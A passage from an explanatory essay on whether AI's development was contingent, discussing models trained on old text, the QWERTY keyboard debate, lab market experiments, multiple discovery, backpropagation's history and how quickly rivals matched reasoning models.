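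How strongly our own existence supports the view that intelligence evolves easily depends on a disputed principle. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so our existence does support that view. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and our existence gives no such support. Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence less affected by the problem, such as signs of intelligence in animals only distantly related to us, because humans could have existed even if those animals were not intelligent.

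The same effect limits what we can learn from the Cold War. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be studying it now, so our survival is weaker evidence that the risk was low than it may seem. The problem is milder for most of AI history, because people would still exist in a world without chatbots. But they would be asking whether whatever their own history had produced was inevitable, and many would probably conclude that it was.

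### Language models trained only on old text

Developers can keep later history out of a language model by training it only on text from before a certain date. They can then ask it, as many times as they like, for a discovery that people made a few years after that date. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

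In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They propose testing such models on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's theoretical computing machine and Carlson's method of photocopying. The results they report are from a more modest test of programming. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a series of problems. The models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on web pages, and every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the example programs. One model, given code that encoded a message by shifting its letters, produced the decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus.

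That is a striking thing to get from text written before digital computers existed, but it is nowhere near a replayed discovery.

Levine and colleagues also used their model to measure how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s, and then the surprise levelled off. We can't treat this as a measure of contingency, because an unfamiliar name can make a description surprising, and an event that would happen in every rerun can still surprise everyone.

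The size of the rise also depends on the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports prediction errors, in bits per byte, for several models on text from before and after their training cutoffs. The error rose by 30% for the paper's own model and by 42% for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. A small model trained on nineteenth-century text had the smallest rise, 19%, but it also predicted text from its own period poorly. Researchers therefore need to compare any rise with that of a control model, a practice that *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a model of classical Chinese, traces to earlier work by Lazaridou and colleagues.

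Later knowledge can also slip into the training text. When asked who was US president in 1936, the 1930 model correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that a book from 1925 may have a new preface from 1960, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. A few leaks may not matter much for imitating the period's style, but in a test of discovery, one modern footnote about relativity could let a model repeat the answer instead of finding it. Developers can't avoid this by retraining a modern model on old books, because it would still have its modern knowledge.

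Researchers don't yet have a model that is capable enough to replay discoveries but hasn't read about them. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the base version of the 1930 model was the best at recognising authentic answers from the period. But when models had to write their own answers, it scored about 20 on the knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Gemini can't be used to replay discoveries because it has certainly read about them. Larger models trained on old text may narrow the gap, and Levine and colleagues plan to build them. Poor scans of old books are part of the difficulty. The Decoder reports that in the team's experiments, training on text from standard scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

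Even a perfect copy of the surviving text would leave out much of what people knew. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* cites a warning by psychologists that elites wrote most historical texts, so a model trained on them may not represent the wider population. For discoveries, the text would also lack unpublished failed experiments and skills learned at the workbench.

A model might also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with history. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can find patterns and prove theorems but can't form a new hypothesis from very little data, as Einstein did. The paper supports this claim with argument rather than experiment. If Zahavy is right, a model's failure to find general relativity would show a limit of language models and wouldn't tell us whether another physicist could have found the theory in Einstein's place. Success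 would be more informative. If a model whose training data contained no leaks from after 1911 reached the theory in many separate attempts, the ideas available in 1911 must have been enough, though we still wouldn't know how long people would have taken to put them together.

The method may suit AI better than physics. *Lüshi-1840* mentions that finance researchers already train families of models with a different cutoff for each year, to keep later information out of their tests. Someone could build a similar family for 2012 to 2017 and ask each model how to improve translation software, to see in which year designs like the transformer begin to appear. AI researchers in those years published most of their ideas as digital text, so the training data would have few scanning errors and would be missing much less of the relevant knowledge.

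## Whether an early lead decides which technology wins

Arthur's model shows how an early lead could decide a contest between technologies that improve with use, but not how often this happens. Historians of technology have looked for real examples, but they have to guess what the losing technology might have become. Experimenters have instead set up small markets they can run many times. Most of the historical argument is about the QWERTY keyboard.

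### How QWERTY became the standard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine printed each letter with a typebar, a metal strip that swung up to strike the underside of the paper. Typebars often jammed when a typist hit their keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so she might not notice a jam until she had printed a whole string of the same letter. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, and rearranged its alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics made most of the remaining changes to the layout.

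The early QWERTY typewriter cost $125 and nearly bankrupted the business that sold it. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling typewriters that avoided jamming altogether. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

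David's explanation is touch typing, which people developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. He calls this *technical interrelatedness*. It led to economies of scale, because the system of machines, typists and typing schools became cheaper to use as more people joined it. The investment was also hard to reverse. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers adapted to typists. Few employers would pay to retrain their staff, because the staff could then take the new skill to another office.

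David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". He thought the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s was better. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had suggested that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

He concludes that QWERTY was inferior and that another layout could have won, but either claim could be true without the other. A poor layout might win every rerun if it always got a strong early push, and if several layouts were equally good, chance might determine which one won.

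### Whether QWERTY is inferior

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard is better than QWERTY in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They cited three ergonomic studies in which the Dvorak layout was faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and concluded that it had no clear advantage.

The Navy's results were also less independent than they seemed. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study, and that he stood to earn licence fees if his keyboard caught on. The US government later commissioned a controlled study of 20 typists, published in 1956. Those using Dvorak's layout made more errors than those using QWERTY, and the lead researcher advised against switching to it.

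Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that even a 2.3% advantage would normally help a product beat its rivals, unless something stood in its way. Kay's point is fair, but a small advantage also limits how much anyone loses by ignoring it. If a QWERTY typist needs 100 hours to learn a layout that is 5% faster, she would have to type for about 2,100 hours to recover that time. For a layout only 2.3% faster, she would need more than 4,400 hours. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, but in the age of typewriters they still needed an employer with the right machine. QWERTY may therefore be slightly inferior and locked in for the reasons David gave, without causing much loss.

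On the typewriter it came with, QWERTY was clearly better than Dvorak's layout would have been. Sholes's typewriter had 44 typebars hanging in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. Only 18 carried numbers or punctuation, so some of the 26 letters had to be next to each other. Kay searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, for consecutive letters on neighbouring typebars. There are 146 cases with QWERTY, or about one per 1,000 words, and 5,599 with an alphabetical keyboard, or one per 26 words. Galbraith and Kay put the number for Dvorak's layout at 2,358.

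Sholes's letters also contradict the popular story that he designed QWERTY to slow typists down. In one, he pointed out that a typist doing 60 words a minute has a sixth of a second for each stroke, so even a tiny delay on each would slow her considerably.

By the time the industry settled on QWERTY, however, a new kind of typewriter was replacing Sholes's. It printed where the typist could see the page, and avoiding neighbouring typebars mattered less. The counts from Twain's book are good evidence that Sholes solved a problem of the 1870s, but they can't show that QWERTY was the best layout in 1900.

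### Whether another layout could have won

People have long suspected that QWERTY has an element of salesmanship, because its top row contains every letter of "typewriter". David wrote that this let salesmen type the brand name quickly to impress customers. Kay tested whether it could be a coincidence. The word has seven different letters, and the top row holds ten of the 26. If someone assigned letters to rows at random, the chance that all seven would land in the top row is

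10/26 × 9/25 × 8/24 × 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.00018

or less than one in 5,000. Kay infers that someone put them there on purpose.

This is the probability of only one feature of the layout, and it holds only if every letter was equally likely to go anywhere. Sholes began with the alphabet, and in 1873 the letters from D to M, apart from E and I, were still in order in the middle row. Moving vowels to the top row helped to prevent jams, because numbers or punctuation separated the typebars of nearly all the letters there. If we take the positions of the five vowels and those eight consonants as given, thirteen letters remain for six places in the top row. The chance that T, Y, P, W and R are all among the six is 8 in 1,716, or about one in 215, which is about 25 times the original figure. Galbraith and Kay now doubt the salesman story too, partly because Sholes's partner, James Densmore,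 seems to have coined the name.

Even if Sholes and Densmore chose every letter carefully, they could have chosen differently. Galbraith and Kay accept that QWERTY was one of several layouts that would have prevented most jams. Swapping V and J, for example, would have put J's typebar beside those of F and G, and English words rarely contain J next to either letter. They tried ten such swaps, and none made typists alternate hands more often, which tends to increase speed. But they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples, and they didn't compare every possible layout. If Sholes had chosen another layout that jammed just as rarely, Remington would probably have sold that one, and touch typists would have learned it.

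Kay concluded in 2011 that QWERTY was "a highly path-dependent outcome". In 2025, he and Galbraith denied that it was path-dependent, though the facts had hardly changed. They associate path dependence with accidents and inferior results, so they count Sholes's skill as evidence against it. But if several layouts would have worked about equally well, a small change in the early 1870s could have given us a different keyboard today, and that is enough for path dependence in the broad sense.

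They have a better argument from modern computers. Anyone can now rearrange the keys with free software, but hardly anyone does so to replace QWERTY. This suggests that most people would gain little by switching. It doesn't show that QWERTY would have won anyway, because people who had grown up with another decent layout would have just as little reason to switch to QWERTY.

Keyboard layouts in other countries provide a partial test. In France, the Adler typewriter had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901, but by 1911 it had AZERTY, which the French still use. Germany uses QWERTZ. So slightly different layouts can persist in neighbouring countries for more than a century. But all of them descend from Sholes's layout, so they are poor evidence about whether a completely different layout, like the Ideal keyboard, could have won.

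The outcome of a rerun depends heavily on when it starts. In 1872 Sholes and Densmore were still rearranging the letters on their keyboard, and one different decision might have produced another layout. In 1880 QWERTY had a small lead that an inventive typing teacher with a different machine might have overturned. By 1905 so many typists had been trained that only a very expensive effort could have replaced it.

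### Reactors and cars

Nuclear reactors are easier to compare than keyboards because countries built several kinds and ran them for decades. Most nuclear power stations have *light-water* reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a combination of gas and graphite. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. Light water had a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors, although Cowan notes that people consider it inferior to other designs.

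The lead of light-water reactors was not obvious to everyone at the time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Britain built many of them, and Canada built heavy-water reactors that still supply electricity.

These plants show that the alternatives worked, but a direct comparison of costs would still favour light water because engineers have had far more practice with it. Arthur saw the same difficulty with steam cars.

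Cowan's case is stronger evidence that an early lead can decide the winner than that the winner was a matter of luck. A submarine needs a compact reactor, whereas a power station needs cheap and reliable electricity, so the best design for the Navy was not necessarily the best for civilian use. But the Navy had good reasons for wanting nuclear submarines and would probably have wanted them in most reruns from 1946. If light water also suited submarines best, it would have had a head start in most of those reruns.

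Electric cars had an early lead over petrol cars but lost it. A 2021 model by Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen suggests that many more early American carmakers would have chosen electric cars if the electricity grid had expanded sooner. This fits Page's view that petrol won largely because electricity was scarce outside cities. Electrifying the countryside years earlier would have taken enormous investment, so the model is evidence that a large change could have altered which technology won, but not that a small one could.

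### Laboratory markets

In standard economic theory, a market can settle on an inferior product if everyone expects everyone else to use it. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether this happens when people play for real money. Their players chose between two *platforms*, which are places or services that bring together two kinds of user, such as buyers and sellers.

Each market had four players, two of each kind. A player earned more if players of the other kind chose the same platform, and less if the other player of their own kind did. Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, which gave it a head start. Players could then choose either platform in each of the next ten rounds.

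In one version, each player earned 9 points a round if all four were on platform A and 7 points if all four were on platform B. Anyone who switched platforms alone earned only 1 point. If everyone was on B, nobody had a reason to move unless others did too, so a market that started on B could have stayed there. Yet HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, reports that the market always went to the better platform.

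The economist Tyler Cowen took this as a reason to reject David's theory. In a blog post, Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment didn't really have increasing returns in David's sense. He has a point, because players built up no skills or equipment that tied them to a platform and could switch after every round without losing their earnings. The experiment shows that expectations alone may be too weak to keep four people on a worse platform, but it can't show whether thousands of trained typists would have switched from a worse keyboard.

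Even the result for expectations was fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students in Norway and again saw nearly everyone move to the superior platform. They then raised only one payoff, the one for a player who was on the inferior platform with both players of the other kind while the competitor of their own kind was elsewhere, like the only seller in a market with two buyers. In the version above, this payoff on B rose from 8 points to 19.

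In theory the bonus shouldn't have mattered, because it didn't change anyone's best response to what the others were doing. A player in that position would have chosen B anyway, since moving to A would have earned them only 1 point. The position also couldn't last, because the absent competitor was earning 1 point and could get 7 by moving to B.

In practice it made a large difference. The table shows the superior platform's average share of choices in the last ten rounds of this version, calculated from each market's results.

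| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 99% | 51% |
| Inferior | 93% | 24% |

Each figure comes from only four or five markets, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Heggedal and Helland saw a similar collapse when B was the better platform and the bonus was on A. They explain it by people repeating choices that earned them a lot of points before. A player who had once earned 19 points on B kept going back, even though the other players' choices rarely made that score possible again.

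The head start made little difference when the payoffs already led people to the better platform, and much more when they didn't. Heggedal and Helland add that the failures were not like QWERTY, because players in these markets kept changing platforms instead of settling on the worse one. Their figures suggest at least one exception, a market where players chose the superior platform only twice in their last 40 choices. All four players must have been on the inferior platform in at least eight of those ten rounds.

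Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found in *Competing Matchmakers* that markets settled on the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. But Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* reports that players in the same research project converged on one platform even when both were identical, so convergence alone is not evidence that the winner was better.

### The Music Lab

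*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes the experiment that comes closest to rerunning a market. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download for free. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

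Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the people who saw these counts among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. Because the worlds also had the same songs and the same kind of people, any large differences between them had to come from chance differences in who arrived first and what they liked.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of all downloads in one world with its share in another. Write *m*<sub>i,j</sub> for the share of song *i* in world *j*. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and the unpredictability of the song is the average difference over all of them:

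*u*<sub>i</sub> = (1/28) × the sum of |*m*<sub>i,j</sub> − *m*<sub>i,k</sub>| over all pairs of worlds *j* and *k*

For example, suppose a song gets 5% of downloads in four worlds and 1% in the other four. Its share differs by 4 percentage points in 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds and not at all in the rest, so its unpredictability is the average difference, 16 × 4/28, or about 2.3 points. The overall measure is the average unpredictability of all 48 songs.

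Any two groups will differ partly because they contain different people. Salganik and colleagues estimated this difference by splitting the participants who saw no counts into two random halves, repeating the split 1,000 times.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. According to *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), unpredictability in the first version was 0.8 points among people who saw the counts and 0.5 among those who didn't, compared with about 1.3 and 0.4 in the second. The average song had a share of 2.1%, so when people saw the counts in the second version, a song's share typically differed between two worlds by more than half the average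 share.

Quality limited these swings but didn't remove them. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose without seeing the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied the most in rank, while the best songs varied the most in their share of downloads, because a good song might win by a little in one world and by a lot in another.

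Krumme and colleagues found that the counts strongly affected which songs people chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. An early lead brought a song more listeners, who then judged it for themselves.

Such independent judgement only partly corrected the early accidents in a model that Krumme and colleagues based on the Polya urn and extended from about 2,500 plays to 100,000. Better songs gained ground, and downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 to 51, but unpredictability fell only from 1.2 points to about 0.8. Without the counts, it fell to 0.005 points, about a hundredth of its earlier level. If real listeners behaved like those in the model, a lead due to luck would shrink slowly and could still matter after 40 times as many plays.

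Unlike users of most technology, music listeners can enjoy many options and don't need to choose the same ones as their friends. This makes the result more striking, because listeners had no need for the compatibility that tied typists to QWERTY. But people can more easily disagree about which song is better than about which machine is, since engineers can often measure how well a machine works.

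### When a head start decides the result

An early lead is most likely to decide the winner when the competitors are close in quality. The identical platforms, the middling songs and the several layouts that would have suited Sholes's machine all fit this pattern. When one option was clearly better, as in Hossain and Morgan's original markets, people usually found it despite the other's lead. AI researchers may have settled by chance on one of several similar network designs. They are less likely to have settled by chance on a method when another would have been far better with the same effort, but this is hard to check because nobody has spent comparable effort on most of the rejected methods.

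A lead lasts longer when people build up something they would lose by switching. A typist's skill worked on only one layout, and experience with light-water reactors was of limited use for gas-cooled ones. Some investments in AI are similar, such as software written for one kind of network, but much of the rest carries over, including data, mathematics and general programming skills. Developers also regularly train new models from scratch and could choose a different design each time. Users would lose even less if the method changed, because they can use a chatbot without knowing what kind of network produces its answers. Customers may be tied to a company's service, as Fletcher and Khan suggest, without being tied to its method.

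Lock-in also depends on whether one person or company can switch alone. A typist who learned the Ideal keyboard needed an employer who owned one, and a player who left platform B alone earned almost nothing. An AI company that finds a better method can use it immediately, whatever its competitors do, and if it works, they have good reason to copy it. This makes lock-in to a much worse method less likely in AI than in keyboards.

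The clearest similarity between AI and the Music Lab seems to be that popularity affects what people try. Researchers can't test every idea, so they tend to start with methods that have already worked for someone else. Like the Music Lab's listeners, they can judge the results for themselves, but only for the methods they test. If a small, cheap experiment can reveal a better method, a bad early choice should not last long. But a method that becomes better only after years of work or with very large amounts of computation may never be tested properly, so an early lead could last for decades.

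## Whether someone else would have made the same AI discoveries

An early lead matters less if other people were about to reach the same method. In a *multiple discovery*, two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery. If most AI discoveries are multiples, removing one researcher or company from a rerun of history would change when a discovery happened and who got credit for it, but probably not whether it happened. Barnett and colleagues rely on pairs of inventors such as Hall and Héroult for this reason.

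### Merton's claim that multiples are normal

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are focused on the problem. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiple discoveries (those made independently by different people) in 1922, and Merton found 261 in 1961. His own hypothesis was an example, since he noticed that people had been rediscovering the importance of multiple discoveries for centuries.

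*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's much bolder 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including *singletons*, which seem to have only one discoverer. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains Merton's reasoning, scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect rivals close behind. A singleton may therefore be a discovery that rivals would have made too if the first discoverer had not published.

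On this reading, a discovery with one known finder supports the claim as well as one with three, so no list of discoveries could refute it. Cases where later researchers never heard of the first discovery are more informative. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. But we wouldn't know about any finding of his that was lost and never repeated.

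Lists of multiples also grow with the effort people put into compiling them. Edge's *Poundstone's Law* proposes that co-discoverers of great ideas emerge in proportion to the time spent looking for them. Historians have studied calculus, evolution and the telephone closely, so a long list of famous multiples is weak evidence about ordinary discoveries.

### What chance alone would produce

Many multiples would occur even if discovery were largely a matter of luck. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, used a simple probability model of multiples. Imagine a large number of possible findings and a large number of researchers, each with a small, independent chance of making any given finding within some period. The number of people who make a particular finding then follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the average is μ, the probability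 that exactly *k* people make it is

μ<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−μ</sup>/*k*!

With an average of one discoverer per finding, the probability that nobody makes it is 1/*e*, or 37%. The probability of exactly one discoverer is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Researchers therefore make 63% of the possible findings, and about 42% of those have two or more discoverers. So multiple discovery can be common even when researchers miss more than a third of the possible findings.

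In this model, every finding has the same 63% chance of appearing in each rerun, so a singleton (a finding with one discoverer) is just as likely to return as a finding with four. This result agrees with Merton's view of singletons, but only because the model assumes all findings are equally likely.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical setting rather than from individual genius. But the number of discoverers had a long tail, which does not fit a Poisson distribution. (Two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same finding, so some of these multiples may be only near relations.)

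We would expect a long tail if far more researchers pursue some findings than others. Suppose a tenth of the possible findings are popular and average 5.5 discoverers each, while the rest average 0.5. The overall average is still one.

| Discoverers | All findings equally likely | A tenth are popular targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 2.3% |
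| 4 or more | 1.9% | 8.1% |

When the model includes popular targets, 39% of the findings that someone makes are multiples, close to the 42% in the simpler model. But a finding that had several discoverers the first time now has a 72% chance of appearing in a rerun, compared with 40% for a singleton, whereas the two were equally likely to reappear in the simpler model. The popular targets appear in more than 99% of reruns.

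### Measured rates

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers estimates of how often researchers independently make the same discovery, using methods that don't start from famous examples. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists usually submit their models of proteins to a confidential database before publication, so the database shows when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Among American patents, the rate was at most about 0.02%.

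If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years is 54–67%. Clancy thinks important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people are looking for them. The protein group with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly robust but its branches and twigs are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people try to find them.

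Researchers who cannot read one another's work tend to study increasingly different topics, which also counts against the idea that everyone would eventually make the same discoveries. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics scientists on the two sides wrote about became less alike each year. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he knew in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

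None of these studies covered AI research. Many AI researchers work on the same few goals, such as higher scores on well-known tests, so discoveries that serve those goals are probably more like the popular proteins than like a typical patent.

### The delay from losing one discoverer

If five other groups are working on a problem, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 0.2 per year, removing the group that actually made the discovery causes an expected delay of

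1/(5 × 0.2) = 1 year

Suppose five groups work independently on the same discovery, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of five years. The expected wait for the first success is one year, with a 14% chance that the discovery is still missing after two years and a 5% chance after three. A funder who supported only one group would save four grants, but the expected wait would rise to five years. Merton made a related point against policies that treat duplicated research as waste.

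We rarely know these rates, and uncertainty about them makes the expected delay longer. If the problem is equally likely to be this easy, with an expected delay of one year, or ten times harder, with an expected delay of ten years, the overall expected delay is 5.5 years. We can't infer these rates from lists of multiple discoveries because, as Merton pointed out, we usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

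Some researchers would be much harder to replace than others. Merton thought that other people would eventually repeat all of a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of people. Removing a great researcher from a rerun might therefore delay AI by many years, even if removing any one of their results would delay it only a little.

### Backpropagation

*Backpropagation* is how a computer works out which way to adjust each of a neural network's weights during training. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. One backward pass gives the answer for every weight. Without backpropagation, someone might have to change one weight at a time and run the network again, which would take a million runs for a network with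 a million weights.

Seppo Linnainmaa described this kind of backward calculation in 1970, in his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He was studying how rounding errors at each step of a computation affect the final result, and did not apply the method to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the idea in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences, and in the early 1980s he wrote about using it for neural networks. By 1985 David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each reached a version of it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature*, and the method became widely used.

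Merton observed that scientists often overlook a published idea until someone rediscovers it, which may partly explain why the earlier versions had so little effect. Linnainmaa wrote in Finnish about rounding errors, so neural network researchers had little reason to look for his thesis. Werbos was closer to the subject, but few people were working on neural networks in 1974, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had drawn attention to the limits of simple ones five years earlier.

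Rumelhart and colleagues had faster computers, a larger audience and a persuasive demonstration. In it, they trained a network on the relationships in two family trees, and some of its internal units came to represent features that nobody had given it, such as which generation a person belonged to.

If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had never worked together, other people would still have found backpropagation, because Parker and LeCun already had. It is harder to say when other researchers would have taken it up. Werbos described the method in his 1974 thesis, but most researchers did not use it until after the *Nature* paper twelve years later.

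The number of discoverers also depends on how the discovery is described. By 1970, at least one person had found a way to calculate how each step of a computation affects the result. By 1986, at least four people or groups had found a way to train networks with several layers, counting Rumelhart and colleagues as one. Arguably only one produced a demonstration that persuaded researchers to train networks this way. Someone who counts all of these as the same discovery will find many cases of independent discovery, but will learn little about whether neural networks would have become popular again in the 1980s.

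### Reasoning models

A *reasoning model* is a language model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train it partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, in September 2024. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced its own, Kimi k1.5. R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

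OpenAI and two competitors had similar results within about four months, but the competitors knew a good deal about OpenAI's results. OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to reason. The competitors therefore knew which general approach had worked and that it was worth an expensive attempt.

They did not know the details of the training, and OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, found that o1 spent about as long "thinking" as DeepSeek's model but showed users nothing while doing so.

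DeepSeek may also have learned from o1 more directly, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025).

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says he can't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories have tried to replicate DeepSeek's method, and he thinks their results show that it probably works well enough without OpenAI's examples. In a rerun where OpenAI never builds o1, whether the method needs those examples matters more than whether DeepSeek actually used them.

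There is some evidence that DeepSeek would have built a reasoning model even if OpenAI had not announced o1-preview. In February 2024, seven months before that announcement, DeepSeek published a mathematics model improved with the same reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. It also released a preview of its own reasoning model only ten weeks after o1-preview, which suggests that it had already done much of the work. But this evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have spent as much on the approach so soon if nobody had shown that it worked.

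R1 and Kimi k1.5 appeared on the same day, so neither company could have copied the other's finished model. Both reported doing without some complicated techniques, such as a separate model to score each reasoning step. This is good evidence that several groups could find a simple method once they knew about o1. It is much weaker evidence about a world without o1, because both companies had seen the same announcement, which is Galton's problem again. Outsiders also cannot check how similar the discoveries were, since OpenAI did not publish its full training method.

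### How quickly others match a result

In a 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson measured how long the leading companies stay ahead. They compared *closed* models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Their measure of capability combines the results of many benchmarks.

Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

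Some advances took much longer to match than others. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open-weight model matched GPT-4, whereas R1 appeared four months after o1-preview.

These figures may understate the gap. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Models with similar scores may also differ in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they think newer open-weight models can do many of the same programming tasks as closed ones.

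Matching a leader's result is different from discovering it independently, because followers know which goals are achievable and can read published papers, hire experienced staff and sometimes train on the leader's outputs. If we treated a four-month lag as the time to an independent discovery, it would imply 15 separate groups that each succeed at a rate of 0.2 per year. A few groups that learn quickly from the leader could produce the same lag, but they might take far longer without a leader.

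On the other hand, the first group to replace a missing leader might not release its weights. In Epoch AI's data for late April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within about three points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight model was about eight points behind the leader. If OpenAI had stopped work that month, Anthropic or Google would probably have reached OpenAI's next result before any open-weight developer. The delay in a rerun could therefore be shorter or longer than the four-month lag.

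### Having an idea and paying to test it

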